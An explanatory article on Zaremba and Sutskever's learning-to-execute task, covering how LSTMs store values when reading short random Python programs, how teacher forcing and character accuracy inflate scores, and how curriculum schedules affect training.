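# Learning-to-execute tasks and the memory of neural networks

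## Recurrent networks and the problem of remembering over long sequences

In the learning-to-execute task, a neural network reads the text of a computer program one character at a time and must produce the output the program would print. Zaremba and Sutskever introduced the task in *Learning to Execute* (2014) to find out what a recurrent neural network can learn to compute. The network reads each character once and cannot go back, so it must remember every number and variable that the rest of the program will need. The task therefore tests memory as well as calculation. Recurrent networks had a known weakness in memory long before 2014, which follows from the way they read their input.

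### Reading a sequence into a state

A neural network computes its output through weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A recurrent neural network (RNN) applies this to sequences. It takes in one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after every item:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
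```

Here x_t is the item at step t, written as a vector, and h_t is the state after that step. W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can read a sequence of any length. It computes its output at step t from h_t alone.

The third item of a sequence can therefore affect the hundredth output only through the 97 state updates in between. Whatever the network retains has to fit in the state, which does not grow with the sequence. In principle, the state can hold a lot of information. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, point out that N units restricted to the values 0 and 1 could represent 2^N different states, and real-valued units could represent more. For most of the history of these networks,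 the harder problem was getting them to use that capacity.

### Why error signals shrink or grow

Training an RNN means asking, for each weight, how a small change to it would change the final error. The answer is the gradient, and the usual way to compute it is backpropagation through time, which treats the network as a very deep one with a layer for every step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the error at step t as a sum over all earlier steps k. Each term in that sum contains a product with one factor for every step between k and t:

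```
∂h_t/∂h_k = ∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) × ∂h_(t-1)/∂h_(t-2) × ... × ∂h_(k+1)/∂h_k
```

In a network with a single unit, no squashing function, and h_t = u × h_(t-1), the gradient is multiplied by u for each step it travels back in time. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 scales the gradient by 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, and a weight of 1.1 scales it by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. In the first case the gradient vanishes. An item read 100 steps ago has almost no effect on the weight update, while the gradient for an item read one step ago is scaled by 0.9, so training adjusts the network to recent items and barely changes how it handles distant ones. In the second case the gradient explodes, and one update can move the weights far from useful values.

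In a full network each factor also includes the slope of the squashing function, which makes the problem worse. The slope of tanh is at most 1. The slope of the logistic sigmoid, which maps numbers to between 0 and 1 and was the common choice in the 1990s, is at most 1/4. A sigmoid unit with a recurrent weight of 1 thus passes back at most a quarter of the error at each step, and less than a millionth after ten steps. Pascanu and colleagues prove that the signal must vanish whenever the matrix U cannot stretch any vector by as much as 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the squashing function. Larger weights do not easily solve this. In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw on Hochreiter's 1991 thesis to note that large weights push a sigmoid unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

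Exploding gradients turned out to be easier to treat than vanishing ones. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which scales the gradient back to a threshold length whenever it exceeds that length and keeps its direction. Clipping cannot restore a vanished gradient, which holds no usable signal to rescale. In their experiments, on a test in which the network must report the order of two widely separated symbols, neither plain gradient descent nor gradient descent with clipping could solve sequences longer than 20 steps. When they added a penalty that discouraged the error signal from shrinking on its way back through the sequence, the network solved every length up to 200 steps.

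### Long short-term memory

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber changed the network instead of the training. For an error to pass back through a unit unchanged, the slope of the unit's activation function multiplied by the weight of its connection to itself must equal 1 at every step. This requires the unit to be linear, and they fixed the weight of its self-connection at 1. They called this the "constant error carrousel".

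A unit that holds its value indefinitely is hard to train on its own. The same incoming weight has to let a relevant item in and keep all later items out, and the same outgoing weight has to release the stored value at the right moment and hold it back at all others. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, addresses this with two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. One gate multiplies what enters the unit, and the other multiplies what leaves it.

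The 1997 cell could only add to its contents. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins later observed that on a continuous stream, with no marked points at which to reset the network, the state may grow without limit until the network breaks down. They added a third gate, the forget gate, which lets a cell clear itself. The version that Zaremba and Sutskever trained has all three:

```
f = sigm(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)      forget gate
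i = sigm(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)      input gate
o = sigm(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)      output gate
g = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1) + b_g)      candidate value

c_t = f × c_(t-1) + i × g                  cell
h_t = o × tanh(c_t)                        output of the cell
```

Here sigm is the logistic sigmoid, and the gates multiply values element by element. The state now consists of both c_t and h_t.

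The equation for c_t lets the cell hold a value over many steps. Suppose a cell holds 0.7. With f at 1 and i at 0, it keeps that value for as long as the gates stay there. With f at 0 and i at 1, the candidate replaces the old value. With both at 1, the cell keeps a running total. A plain tanh unit with a self-connection of 1 instead squashes its contents at every step, so 0.7 becomes 0.60 after one step. After a hundred steps, a starting value of 0.7 has become 0.120 and a starting value of 0.5 has become 0.119, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart.

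The same line also preserves the error signal. With the gates held fixed, the derivative of c_t with respect to c_(t-1) is f. The product over 100 steps is 1 if f is 1, but if f is 0.9 it falls to 0.000027, the same as in the plain network. The forget gate thus brought back some of the decay that the original design had removed, and the gates' initial values matter a good deal. Martens and Sutskever (2011), in *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, trained LSTMs for comparison and report in their supplementary materials that it helped to add 3.0 to the constant b_f. With the other inputs to the gate near zero, f then starts at about 0.95.

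### Reading first, writing afterwards

An RNN that emits one output per input suits problems in which the two line up. In translation they do not: the output may be longer or shorter than the input, and in a different order. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, dealt with this by separating reading from writing. The network reads the whole input and produces nothing. Its final state, v, then becomes the starting point for writing the output, one symbol at a time, until the network emits an end marker. Each new symbol depends on v and on the symbols already written:

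```
p(y_1, ..., y_n | input) = p(y_1 | v) × p(y_2 | v, y_1) × ... × p(y_n | v, y_1, ..., y_(n-1))
```

The translation system used one LSTM to read the input and another to write the output, while Zaremba and Sutskever used a single LSTM for both. In either case, all information about the input has to pass through the vector v to reach the output. In Sutskever and colleagues' translation system, v held 8,000 numbers (four layers of 1,000 cells, with two numbers per cell), whether the sentence had five words or a hundred. Attention, which lets the writing network use a stored vector for every input position, was already in use for translation by then, but this design did not include it.

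The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 33.3 for an established phrase-based system. The experiments also showed that distance still affected an LSTM's performance. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the words of each source sentence but not the target sentence, the BLEU score of a single network rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first source word right beside the first target word. They believe this helped by giving training a short path along which to start learning, though they say they lack a complete explanation. Reversal does not shorten the average distance between a word and its translation. For a three-word sentence translated word by word, the distances are 3, 3 and 3 in the normal order and 1, 3 and 5 in reverse.

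Two scoring choices can considerably change how capable such a network appears. The first is whether to use teacher forcing, which means giving the network the correct previous symbols as it predicts the next one, regardless of what it actually predicted. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but Zaremba and Sutskever also used it when they measured accuracy, and they warn that a network continuing from its own output would "almost surely" score lower. The second is whether to count the share of individual output symbols that are right (character accuracy) or the share of whole outputs that are right (sequence accuracy).

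One learning-to-execute test program adds 6404 and 8074. The correct output is 14478 followed by a full stop, and one trained network gave 14498. Five of the six symbols are right, so character accuracy is 83 per cent, while sequence accuracy is zero. After the network wrote the wrong 9, teacher forcing gave it the correct 7 before it predicted the 8. The gap between the two measures can also be wide over many examples. If each symbol were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 74 per cent of six-symbol outputs would be entirely right. Teacher forcing can raise character accuracy, but it doesn't change sequence accuracy when the network always writes its most probable symbol, because an output without errors is the same with or without teacher forcing.

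### Tests of long memory before 2014

Researchers had by then developed a small set of artificial tests. In the good ones, every training example places the relevant items far from where the network needs them and fills the gap with distractions. A good test must also be too hard to solve quickly by random guessing. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that repeatedly choosing random weights until a network worked could solve several tests faster than the earlier methods those tests had been used to promote.

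In the simplest test in "Long Short-Term Memory", the network reads a marked symbol near the start of a sequence, then a long run of other symbols, and has to name the marked one at the end. In an easy version with two possible sequences, a standard RNN succeeded in 78 per cent of trials at a delay of 4 steps and in none at a delay of 10. The LSTM solved a harder version, with random distractors, at delays of 1,000 steps.

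In the adding problem, each item in a sequence pairs a random number between −1 and 1 with a marker. Two of the numbers carry a special marker, and at the end the network must give their sum to within a small tolerance. On sequences of at least 1,000 items, an LSTM with only 93 weights got about 1 test sequence in 2,560 wrong after some 853,000 training sequences. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber recognized that the test might favor their design, because a cell that accumulates its inputs already adds, so they replaced the sum with a product. The LSTM learned this too, but at length 100 it needed about seventeen times as many training sequences as for addition and still got 14 of 2,560 test sequences wrong. In a further test, the network had to identify the order in which two or three marked symbols had appeared.

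The copy task requires more storage and no calculation. The network reads a short random string, waits through a long stretch of blanks, and on a signal reproduces the string in order. The closest experiment in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, which later papers often credit for the task, requires recalling only a single symbol. Martens and Sutskever used the copy task in 2011 under the name "noiseless memorization", with 5 bits in one version and ten symbols drawn from five, or about 23 bits, in another. They counted a run as successful only if the network made errors in fewer than 1 per cent of test sequences. With a more elaborate training method, plain RNNs of 100 units met this standard on delays of up to 200 steps, although some runs failed.

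The copy task remains in use. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) tested whether networks could hold ten symbols over delays of 100 and 250 steps. A plain RNN diverged. An RNN whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of vectors, a standard protection against vanishing gradients, nearly solved the task at the shorter delay but then lost the solution, and it never beat guessing at the longer one. Dobson and Ragni argue that stable gradients are not enough, because inputs from different steps can still merge into the same few directions of the state. The network that succeeded shifts each input into its own slot, and its state has to grow with the sequence. Its success supports their explanation, but it lacks the fixed-size state that makes the ordinary RNN interesting.

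These tests do involve some work on stored values, but each network learned only one operation: a sum, a product or a judgement of order. Because that operation was the same in every training example, the network could store it in its weights. It applied the operation once, to two or three items. The copy task stores more items but applies no operation to them. No test required a network to work out from the input which operation to perform, or to use the result of one operation in the next, though even a two-line program can require both.

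## Short random programs as a memory test for the LSTM

A program spells out its own operations, so a network that reads one cannot rely on a single operation stored in its weights. Zaremba and Sutskever built a generator that produces such programs at random, in a small subset of the Python language, and pairs each program with the number it prints. The first example in their paper is below, with a note after each # sign on what the line does:

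```
j=8584               # j starts at 8584
for x in range(8):   # do the next line eight times
  j+=920             # add 920 to j
b=(1500+j)           # b is 1500 more than j
print((b+7567))      # print the sum of b and 7567
```

The correct output is 25011, followed by a full stop to mark the end. The numbers, the operations and their order change from one example to the next, so the LSTM can store a method for adding in its weights but must hold what to add in its state.

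The network starts with no information about what the characters mean, such as that "+" stands for addition or that 7 follows 6. Consistently replacing every character with another would make the programs unreadable to a person but the task no harder for the network.

### How the generator builds a program

Two settings, length and nesting, control how hard the programs are. Length sets the number of digits in the integers. The generator draws each integer uniformly from 1 to 10^length, so at length 4, nine in ten integers have exactly four digits. Nesting is the number of operations the generator may combine in one program.

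The generator works with a stack, a list from which it always takes the item it added last. Each item is a piece of code together with its value. The pseudocode that Zaremba and Sutskever give amounts to this:

```
repeat as many times as the nesting setting:
    pick one of the six operations at random
    for each operand of the operation:
        if the stack has items, with probability 1/2 take the top one
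        otherwise draw a new random integer
    work out the result, write its code, and put both on the stack

take the top item off the stack and print it
```

The six operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignment, the if-statement and the for-loop. The generator produces the example above in three rounds. In the first, it picks a for-loop and, because the stack is empty, draws 8584 as the starting value and 920 as the amount to add. The stack now holds j, with the value 15944. In the second round, it picks addition, draws 1500 and takes j off the stack. In the third, it picks variable assignment, assigns the sum to b, and adds a new integer, 7567.

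Taking an item off the stack removes it, so a program reads each intermediate result in only one later place, and the network can forget the result after that. Nesting is an upper limit on the number of operations, because if the generator draws only new integers in the last round, the earlier results stay on the stack and never reach the program. One of the sample programs for nesting 2, `print((13*9201))`, contains only one multiplication.

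The generator also assigns each program to the training, validation or test set. It computes a hash of the program's text, which is a number that depends only on the characters, and uses the remainder after dividing by 3 to choose the set. Identical programs always go to the same set, so the network never trains on a test program. Similar programs can still go to different sets. For example, the test set could contain `print((5997-738))` while the training set contains `print((5997-739))` or a program that computes 5997-738 using a variable.

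### Why the programs had to be simple to run

An RNN does a fixed amount of computation for each character, so its total computation grows linearly with the program's length, while its state stays the same size. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore limited the generator to programs that a computer could evaluate in a single pass, in linear time and with constant memory.

General multiplication does not fit these conditions, because the school method takes about n² single-digit products to multiply two n-digit numbers. The generator therefore draws one factor of every product from the range 1 to 4 × length, so that factor is at most 16 at length 4 and 24 at length 6. Multiplying a long number by a one- or two-digit factor takes work proportional to the long number's length.

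Loop counts come from the same small range, because repeatedly adding the same number is multiplication. For example, adding 920 eight times adds 8 × 920, or 7360. The generator never puts one loop inside another, since nested loops can multiply two numbers of any size. Long multiplication needed a different kind of network, the Neural GPU, whose computation grows with the square of the input's length. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes it as the only neural model known at the time to have learned tasks that need more than linear time.

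Even a short loop is harder for the network than for a computer. The computer runs `j+=920` eight times, but the network reads the statement only once, so it has to learn something equivalent to multiplying 920 by 8.

### What the network has to hold, line by line

Suppose the network evaluates each line of the first example immediately after reading it. The table lists what the network must then keep in memory for later lines.

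| After reading | Values still needed | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| `j=8584` | j = 8584 | 4 |
| `for x in range(8):` | j = 8584, loop count 8 | 5 |
| `j+=920` | j = 15944 | 5 |
| `b=(1500+j)` | b = 17444 | 5 |
| `print((b+7567))` | the answer, 25011 | 5 |

The network also needs to hold the variable's name, and it needs more memory partway through a line. Just before the final addition, it holds the nine digits of 17444 and 7567. It could instead store all five numbers in the program and leave the arithmetic to the end, which would take 16 digits plus a record of which operation applies to which number. Training rewards only a correct output, so the network could learn either method or a mixture of the two.

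The order of the output digits makes the task harder, because the network writes the most significant digit first but carries start from the least significant. In 17444 + 7567 = 25011, the second digit is 5 instead of 4 because 444 + 567 exceeds 999. The network must therefore work out most of the sum before it writes the second digit, and remember the remaining digits while it writes.

### Values the program may never use

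Conditional expressions raise the memory demand further. Python writes them as "A if condition else B", with the first value ahead of the condition that decides whether the program needs it. The second example in the paper contains one:

```
i=8827
c=(i-5347)
print((c+8704) if 2641<8500 else 5308)
```

When the network reaches the word "if", it has either computed that c + 8704 is 12184 or stored the two numbers to add. It has to keep this information while it reads 2641 and then 8500, because the program may print the sum. It cannot evaluate the comparison until the second number ends, because 2641 is less than 8500 but not less than 850. At that point it holds 12184, 2641 and 8500, a total of 13 digits, compared with nine at the most demanding point of the first example.

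The condition here is true, so the network has to keep 12184 and ignore 5308. If it were false, the network would have to drop 12184 and copy 5308, which it has only just read. If Python put the condition first, the network could ignore the unwanted value as it read it. The two branches make very different demands because the network has to remember a value before the "if" through the whole comparison, while a simple number after the "else" is usually the last thing in the program.

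The network may have to remember a large number that the program never prints. One test program prints `((17*711621) if 224989>711768 else 267900)`. The network has to hold 17 × 711621, either as the eight-digit product or as its two factors, until it reaches the end of the comparison, which is false.

### The network and its training window

Zaremba and Sutskever used the same network for all their tasks, an LSTM with two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million parameters. Nearly all of the parameters are weights that compute the gates and candidate values. Each layer takes in 800 numbers, 400 from the layer below and 400 from its own previous step, and maps them to 1,600 using 1.28 million weights. They trained on batches of 100 sequences and clipped the gradient to keep it from exploding. They compared four training schedules that differ in how the difficulty of the programs changes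 over time.

Zaremba and Sutskever cut the input into windows of 50 steps. The network's state passes from one window to the next, but the error signal does not, so training cannot link an output to anything the network read more than 50 steps earlier. They note that a program and its output may fall into different windows.

The 50-step limit affects the paper's first example, which is about 58 characters long. The digits of 8584 lie more than 50 steps before the first output symbol, so an error in the output cannot correct how the network stored them. The network can still carry the number forward in its state, but it has to learn how to store such numbers from cases where the number and its effect on the output fall within the same window.

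### Addition and copying

An accuracy of 50 per cent on random programs is hard to judge, so Zaremba and Sutskever added two tasks that are more familiar. In the addition task, the input is a single sum such as `print(398345+425098)`, and the correct output is 823443. Both numbers come from the same range, so they usually have the same number of digits. This makes the task easier, because the network can match the third digit of one number with the third digit of the other as it reads. If the lengths differed, it could not tell which digits to match until the second number ended.

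With the best of the four schedules, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy on sums of two 9-digit numbers. This is character accuracy with teacher forcing, but the choice of measure matters less at this level. Each sum has at most 11 output symbols, counting the full stop, so a 1 per cent error rate means at most 0.11 errors per sum on average, and at least 89 per cent of the sums must be entirely right. The result depended heavily on the schedule, and starting with short numbers and lengthening them step by step did much worse.

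The copy task removes the arithmetic. Zaremba and Sutskever used strings of 5 to 65 random digits with no blanks before the output, so the network has to hold every digit when it finishes reading. They tested two changes to the input that don't affect the correct output.

The first change was to reverse the input, as Sutskever and colleagues had done for translation. This leaves the average distance between a digit and its copy in the output unchanged. In the original order, each digit of an n-digit string is n steps from its copy. In reverse order, the distances are 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 2n − 1. For 65 digits, they run from 1 to 129, so the last digit is almost twice as far from its copy as before.

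Reversing the input still helped, as it had in translation, and the 50-step window may be one reason. In the original order, every digit of a 65-digit string is 65 steps from its copy, so no error signal reaches the step at which the network read that digit. In reverse order, the first 25 output digits are within 50 steps of their source, and the network can learn from those.

The second change was doubling, in which the network reads the string twice, as in `123456789;123456789`, before writing it once. Zaremba and Sutskever found that this helped, even though the second copy adds no information about the output. They suggest that the second reading lets the network correct mistakes and omissions from the first.

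When the input is doubled, the second reading of each digit is as far from its copy in the output as the single reading was, and the state must still hold the same number of digits at the end of reading. The improvement must therefore come from storing the digits more accurately, so some of the errors in the undoubled task were evidently not caused by a lack of memory capacity. Reversing and doubling together gave the best results. Guessing would have scored about 9 per cent.

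Repetition also helps some much larger models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, without letting them reason before answering. Giving the models the whole prompt twice beat giving it once in 47 of 70 pairings of model and benchmark, and lost in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content, not the extra length. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question to the language model Qwen2.5-32B raised its average accuracy by 3.09 points with instructions to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. These models can look back at everything they have read, so repetition cannot be making up for a fixed-size state, as it may for the LSTM.

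### Results on whole programs

Accuracy on programs fell as the integers grew longer and the nesting deeper. The best training schedule beat direct training at the target difficulty in every setting. Zaremba and Sutskever examined 10,000 programs at length 4 and nesting 1 to rule out lucky guessing. There are 12 output symbols (ten digits, the minus sign and the full stop), so a random guess is right 8.3 per cent of the time. The digit 1 is the most common symbol, at 12.7 per cent overall and 20.3 per cent in first position, both well below the network's accuracy.

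The paper's supplement lists 60 test programs with the networks' outputs, ten for each combination of length 4 or 6 and nesting 1, 2 or 3. The network trained with the best schedule got 17 of the 60 outputs entirely right. In 14 programs, the answer is a number that already appears in the program's text, which the program either just prints or selects with a condition. The network got 13 of these right. It got only four right of the other 46, which print the result of a calculation.

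Sixty programs are a small sample, but the results suggest that the network could store and repeat a number far more reliably than it could calculate with one. They are weaker evidence of whether it could follow a condition. In nine of the 14 programs a condition selects the answer, and in seven of those nine the answer is the number after the final "else", which is the last number the network read. A network that always repeated the last number would get all seven right. In the other two, the answer comes before the "if". The network got one of them right and got the first digit of the other wrong.

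### How teacher forcing raises the scores

One of the sample programs is `print((5997-738))`, with the answer 5259. The best network output 5229, which has four of the five symbols right, counting the period that ends the answer. The network was given the correct third digit, 5, before it predicted the 9.

The same thing happens throughout the easiest group, with length 4 and nesting 1. Across the ten samples, the best network got 47 of 55 symbols right, or 85 per cent. Only four of the ten outputs were entirely right.

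Teacher forcing can also give credit to an output that is not a number. For a program whose answer is 10017, one network printed "-000..". A network writing on its own would have stopped at the first full stop. With teacher forcing, the output scores three symbols out of six, because two of the zeros and the final full stop match the target "10017.".

In conditional programs, teacher forcing can reveal to the network which value to print. One sample program chooses between 765618 and 805944, and the first is correct. The best network began with 8, the first digit of the wrong number. Teacher forcing replaced the 8 with the correct 7, and the network then wrote 65618. It had stored the right number but had not correctly determined that this was the one to print. Even so, six of the output's seven symbols were scored as correct.

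Two later groups trained LSTMs on versions of the same tasks and tested them without feeding them the correct symbols. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) used programs with length 5 and nesting up to 2. Its LSTM reached 53 per cent character accuracy and 12 per cent sequence accuracy on full programs, and 78 and 11 per cent on copying strings of up to 55 symbols. Even without teacher forcing, character accuracy was much higher than the share of fully correct answers.

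Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, got higher scores from LSTMs with 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer, again at length 5 and nesting 2. They kept only the last few digits of each result so that loops could not produce very long results. The LSTMs' character accuracy was 99.8 per cent on both copying strings and addition, 97.4 per cent on programs with conditions, and 66.1 per cent on full programs, which also contain loops. The two papers used different setups, so the gap between 53 and 66 per cent may have several causes. The 2018 ranking agrees with the samples printed in 2014, in which the network repeated stored numbers well but calculated badly.

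### Partial accuracy from memorized fragments

Zaremba and Sutskever raised a related objection to their own results. A perfect score requires the correct algorithm, but many shortcuts produce a fairly good score. For addition, they mention that a network could add each column of digits separately and ignore the carries, or memorize every sum of two 2-digit numbers and split longer numbers into pairs of digits.

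When adding two random 8-digit numbers, ignoring all carries gives the right last digit every time and the right digit in each other column about half the time. This gets 57 per cent of the last eight digits right, but only about 1.5 per cent of whole sums. The table of 2-digit sums gets about 79 per cent of those digits and 13 per cent of whole sums right, because it fails only when a carry passes from one pair of digits to the next. A network could therefore reach 79 per cent character accuracy on addition without ever passing a carry between pairs.

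The addition network with the best schedule did more than use either shortcut. The supplement prints ten of its 8-digit sums, and all ten are correct to the last digit, although they contain many carries. A network that used either shortcut would almost certainly have gotten several wrong.

The program results are less convincing. At length 4 and nesting 1, the best network made six errors in ten programs. In all six, the first two symbols and the last digit were right, and the errors fell in between. The last digit of a sum, difference or product can be worked out from the last digits of the numbers, and the first digits need only a rough estimate of the answer. The middle digits depend on carries and borrows. The pattern fits a network that combines an estimate with a memorized rule for the last digit, though ten programs are too few to establish this.

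Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they did not know how heavily their network relied on memorization. They pointed out that a real test would need test programs very different from the training programs, but theirs came from the same distribution. Splitting the data by hash keeps exact copies of training programs out of the test set, but does not make the test programs very different.

Two years later, Price and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Neural GPU, a network whose computation grows faster than the length of its input. They trained it to add 20-digit numbers and tested it on much longer ones. It got every digit right in more than 99 per cent of random sums. They then chose sums in which a carry runs through many digits, such as 999999 + 1. Most of the networks trained on decimal numbers became unreliable when a carry ran through more than about six digits.

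In a random decimal sum, a carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance of six such positions in a row at any given place is about one in a million, so a random test set hardly ever contains such a run. Adding carries of up to 20 digits to the training data raised the length the networks could handle, and they then usually handled a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30.

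## Training on a changing mix of easy and hard programs

An LSTM that starts from random weights struggles to learn anything from long, deeply nested programs, a problem Zaremba and Sutskever call "nearly intractable." Their generator can also produce much easier programs, so they also trained the network on those. A curriculum is a schedule that controls the difficulty of training examples over time, and the choice of curriculum had a large effect on the network's accuracy.

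Length and nesting can serve as difficulty settings because increasing either one requires the network to remember more. The network has to hold two digits to add two one-digit numbers and eight digits to add two four-digit numbers. Each further operation can add an intermediate result that the network must keep until a later line uses it. Greater length also makes the arithmetic harder because it raises the limit on loop counts and small factors.

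### Four strategies for one target

Suppose the aim is to run programs of length 4 and nesting 3. Zaremba and Sutskever compared four ways of getting there.

The baseline strategy uses no curriculum. Every training program has length 4 and nesting 3, so the training and test programs come from the same distribution, which statisticians generally recommend.

The naive strategy starts at length 1 and nesting 1. When the network stops improving on the validation set, the strategy raises the length by one. After length 4, it raises the nesting by one and sets the length back to 1:

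```
nesting 1:   length 1 → 2 → 3 → 4     (stages 1 to 4)
nesting 2:   length 1 → 2 → 3 → 4     (stages 5 to 8)
nesting 3:   length 1 → 2 → 3 → 4     (stages 9 to 12)
```

The schedule has 12 stages, each with only one kind of program. The memory demand does not rise steadily, because the network trains on four-digit numbers in stage 4 and then gets almost none until stage 8. Zaremba and Sutskever also tried increasing nesting before length and saw no noticeable difference.

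Throughout training, the mixed strategy picks a random length from 1 to 4 and, independently, a random nesting from 1 to 3 for each program. All 12 combinations are equally likely, so on average one program in 12 has the target length and nesting.

The combined strategy takes each training program either from the current stage of the naive strategy or from the mixed strategy, so training includes some hard programs from the beginning. The paper does not specify the proportions. If half the programs came from each source, the share at the target setting would be as follows.

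| Strategy | Share at the target setting before stage 12 | Share in stage 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 100% |
| Naive | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Combined, half and half | 4.2% | 54.2% |

### Where each strategy won

On program evaluation, the combined strategy beat the other three at every program length and nesting level that Zaremba and Sutskever tried. The naive strategy sometimes did worse than the baseline, so practice on easy programs could make the network less accurate.

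The differences are easiest to see in the addition task. Of the ten 8-digit sums in the paper's supplement, the combined network got all ten right, the mixed network got eight, and the baseline and naive networks got none. The baseline network typically wrote the first three digits correctly and went wrong after that. The naive network got the hundreds digit wrong in all ten sums, and in eight of them it made no other mistake. A missed carry would put a digit off by one, but eight of the ten wrong digits were off by two or more, so the naive network seems to have kept little usable information about that column.

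On copying, the mixed strategy matched or beat the combined one in some settings, and both always beat the baseline and naive strategies. Zaremba and Sutskever trained these networks until they stopped improving, so the weaker strategies did not just learn more slowly. They later write that the combined strategy was best on both programs and copying, which does not fit their description of the copying results.

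### The hidden state allocation hypothesis

Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the naive strategy fails because of how the network uses its memory. To add two 5-digit numbers, the network has to remember at least five digits before it writes anything. If it has trained only on numbers of up to five digits, nothing pushes it to leave part of its state free, and the most accurate way to store the five digits may well be to spread them over the whole state. When 6-digit numbers arrive, the network has to compress the five digits to make room for the sixth. This reorganization may be hard to learn, and the network has to repeat it each time the numbers get longer.

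The baseline network never has to reorganize its hidden state, because it trains only on the hardest programs. The combined strategy includes long numbers from the start, so the network cannot develop a layout that uses its whole state for short ones. It also includes many examples of a suitable difficulty, drawn from the current stage of the naive strategy. Zaremba and Sutskever call this explanation the hidden state allocation hypothesis.

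Under this hypothesis, the network has difficulty changing how it has learned to lay out its state. The state does not have to be full for this to happen. Two 9-digit numbers contain about 60 bits of information, while the state of the network's 800 cells consists of 1,600 numbers.

Zaremba and Sutskever offered this as a "plausible explanation" but did not test it directly. They compared the accuracy of the four strategies but did not examine how the network stored its digits. The naive network's errors in the hundreds column fit the hypothesis, since a network that failed to make room for a new column might lose one. Ten printed sums are weak evidence, though, and the paper does not discuss the pattern.

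Later work gives some support to the premise that reorganizing a state is slow. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained RNNs on a range of short-term memory tasks. The error stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly. The geometry of the networks' states changed before the drop, and adding a training penalty that encouraged this change made learning faster. However, these networks did not move from easy to hard examples, so the experiments do not show that an earlier layout interferes with a later one.

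### Harder examples compared with easier ones

If the hypothesis is right, including examples harder than the current stage should help. Including easier ones should not have the same effect, because they do not stop the network from filling its state. Collier and Beel (2018) came closest to testing this in *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning*. They trained LSTMs with three layers of 256 cells on three tasks, ten times for each schedule. In the copy task, the network reproduced up to 32 random vectors of 8 bits each. In repeat copy, it wrote up to 13 vectors as many as 13 times. In associative recall, it read up to 12 items, received one of them again, and had to produce the item that followed it.

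The schedules included the naive and combined strategies and Look Back, which takes 10 per cent of its examples from earlier stages and none from later ones. The staged schedules doubled the difficulty when the network met the required accuracy, because moving up one step at a time was slow. The table shows how networks did on the hardest setting of each task.

| Schedule | Source of examples | Copy | Repeat copy | Associative recall |
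|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Target setting only | Solved, fastest | Not solved | Very little progress |
| Naive | Current stage only | Not solved in the time allowed | Solved | Some progress |
| Look Back | 90% current stage, 10% earlier stages | Not solved in the time allowed | Solved | Very little progress |
| Combined | 80% current stage, 20% all stages | Solved | Solved | Some progress |

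The copy results support the hypothesis. Look Back and the combined strategy had to reach the same accuracy at every stage, but only the network trained with the combined strategy got through all the stages in time. Collier and Beel conclude that examples from later stages made learning substantially faster. The evidence is less clear on repeat copy, where all three staged schedules finished at about the same time. The combined strategy also drew twice the share of its examples from outside the current stage, so it differs from Look Back in more than one respect.

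Harder examples could also help simply by giving the network early practice on the next stage, whether or not it has to reorganize its state to get there. Comparing Look Back with the combined strategy cannot separate these two explanations, because both predict that the combined strategy will be faster.

### Forgetting

Another possible weakness of the naive strategy is that the network loses skills it no longer practices. When Collier and Beel tested their networks on a mixture of all difficulty levels, the naive network did hardly better than random guessing on copying, although it had met the required accuracy at each stage it passed. Forgetting also happens when the tasks do not differ in difficulty. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), an RNN learned 18 tasks one after another, and each new task largely overwrote the earlier ones. When training kept returning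 to old tasks, accuracy stayed at 95 per cent or more in almost every test. The network's representations of the tasks kept changing even then, so a recurrent network can reorganize its state without losing what it has learned.

Forgetting may explain the naive strategy's poor results on programs. At the start of stage 5, training returns to one-digit numbers, and by stage 8 the network may have to relearn how to store four-digit ones. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for addition, where the numbers only get longer and the last stage is the target itself. A network that has forgotten how to add short numbers therefore loses almost nothing on the final test.

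*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a schedule designed to prevent forgetting. An algorithm called the Teacher monitors the network's score on each task and picks the tasks whose scores are changing fastest, whether up or down. A rising score means that the network is learning the task, and a falling score means that it is forgetting the task and needs more practice.

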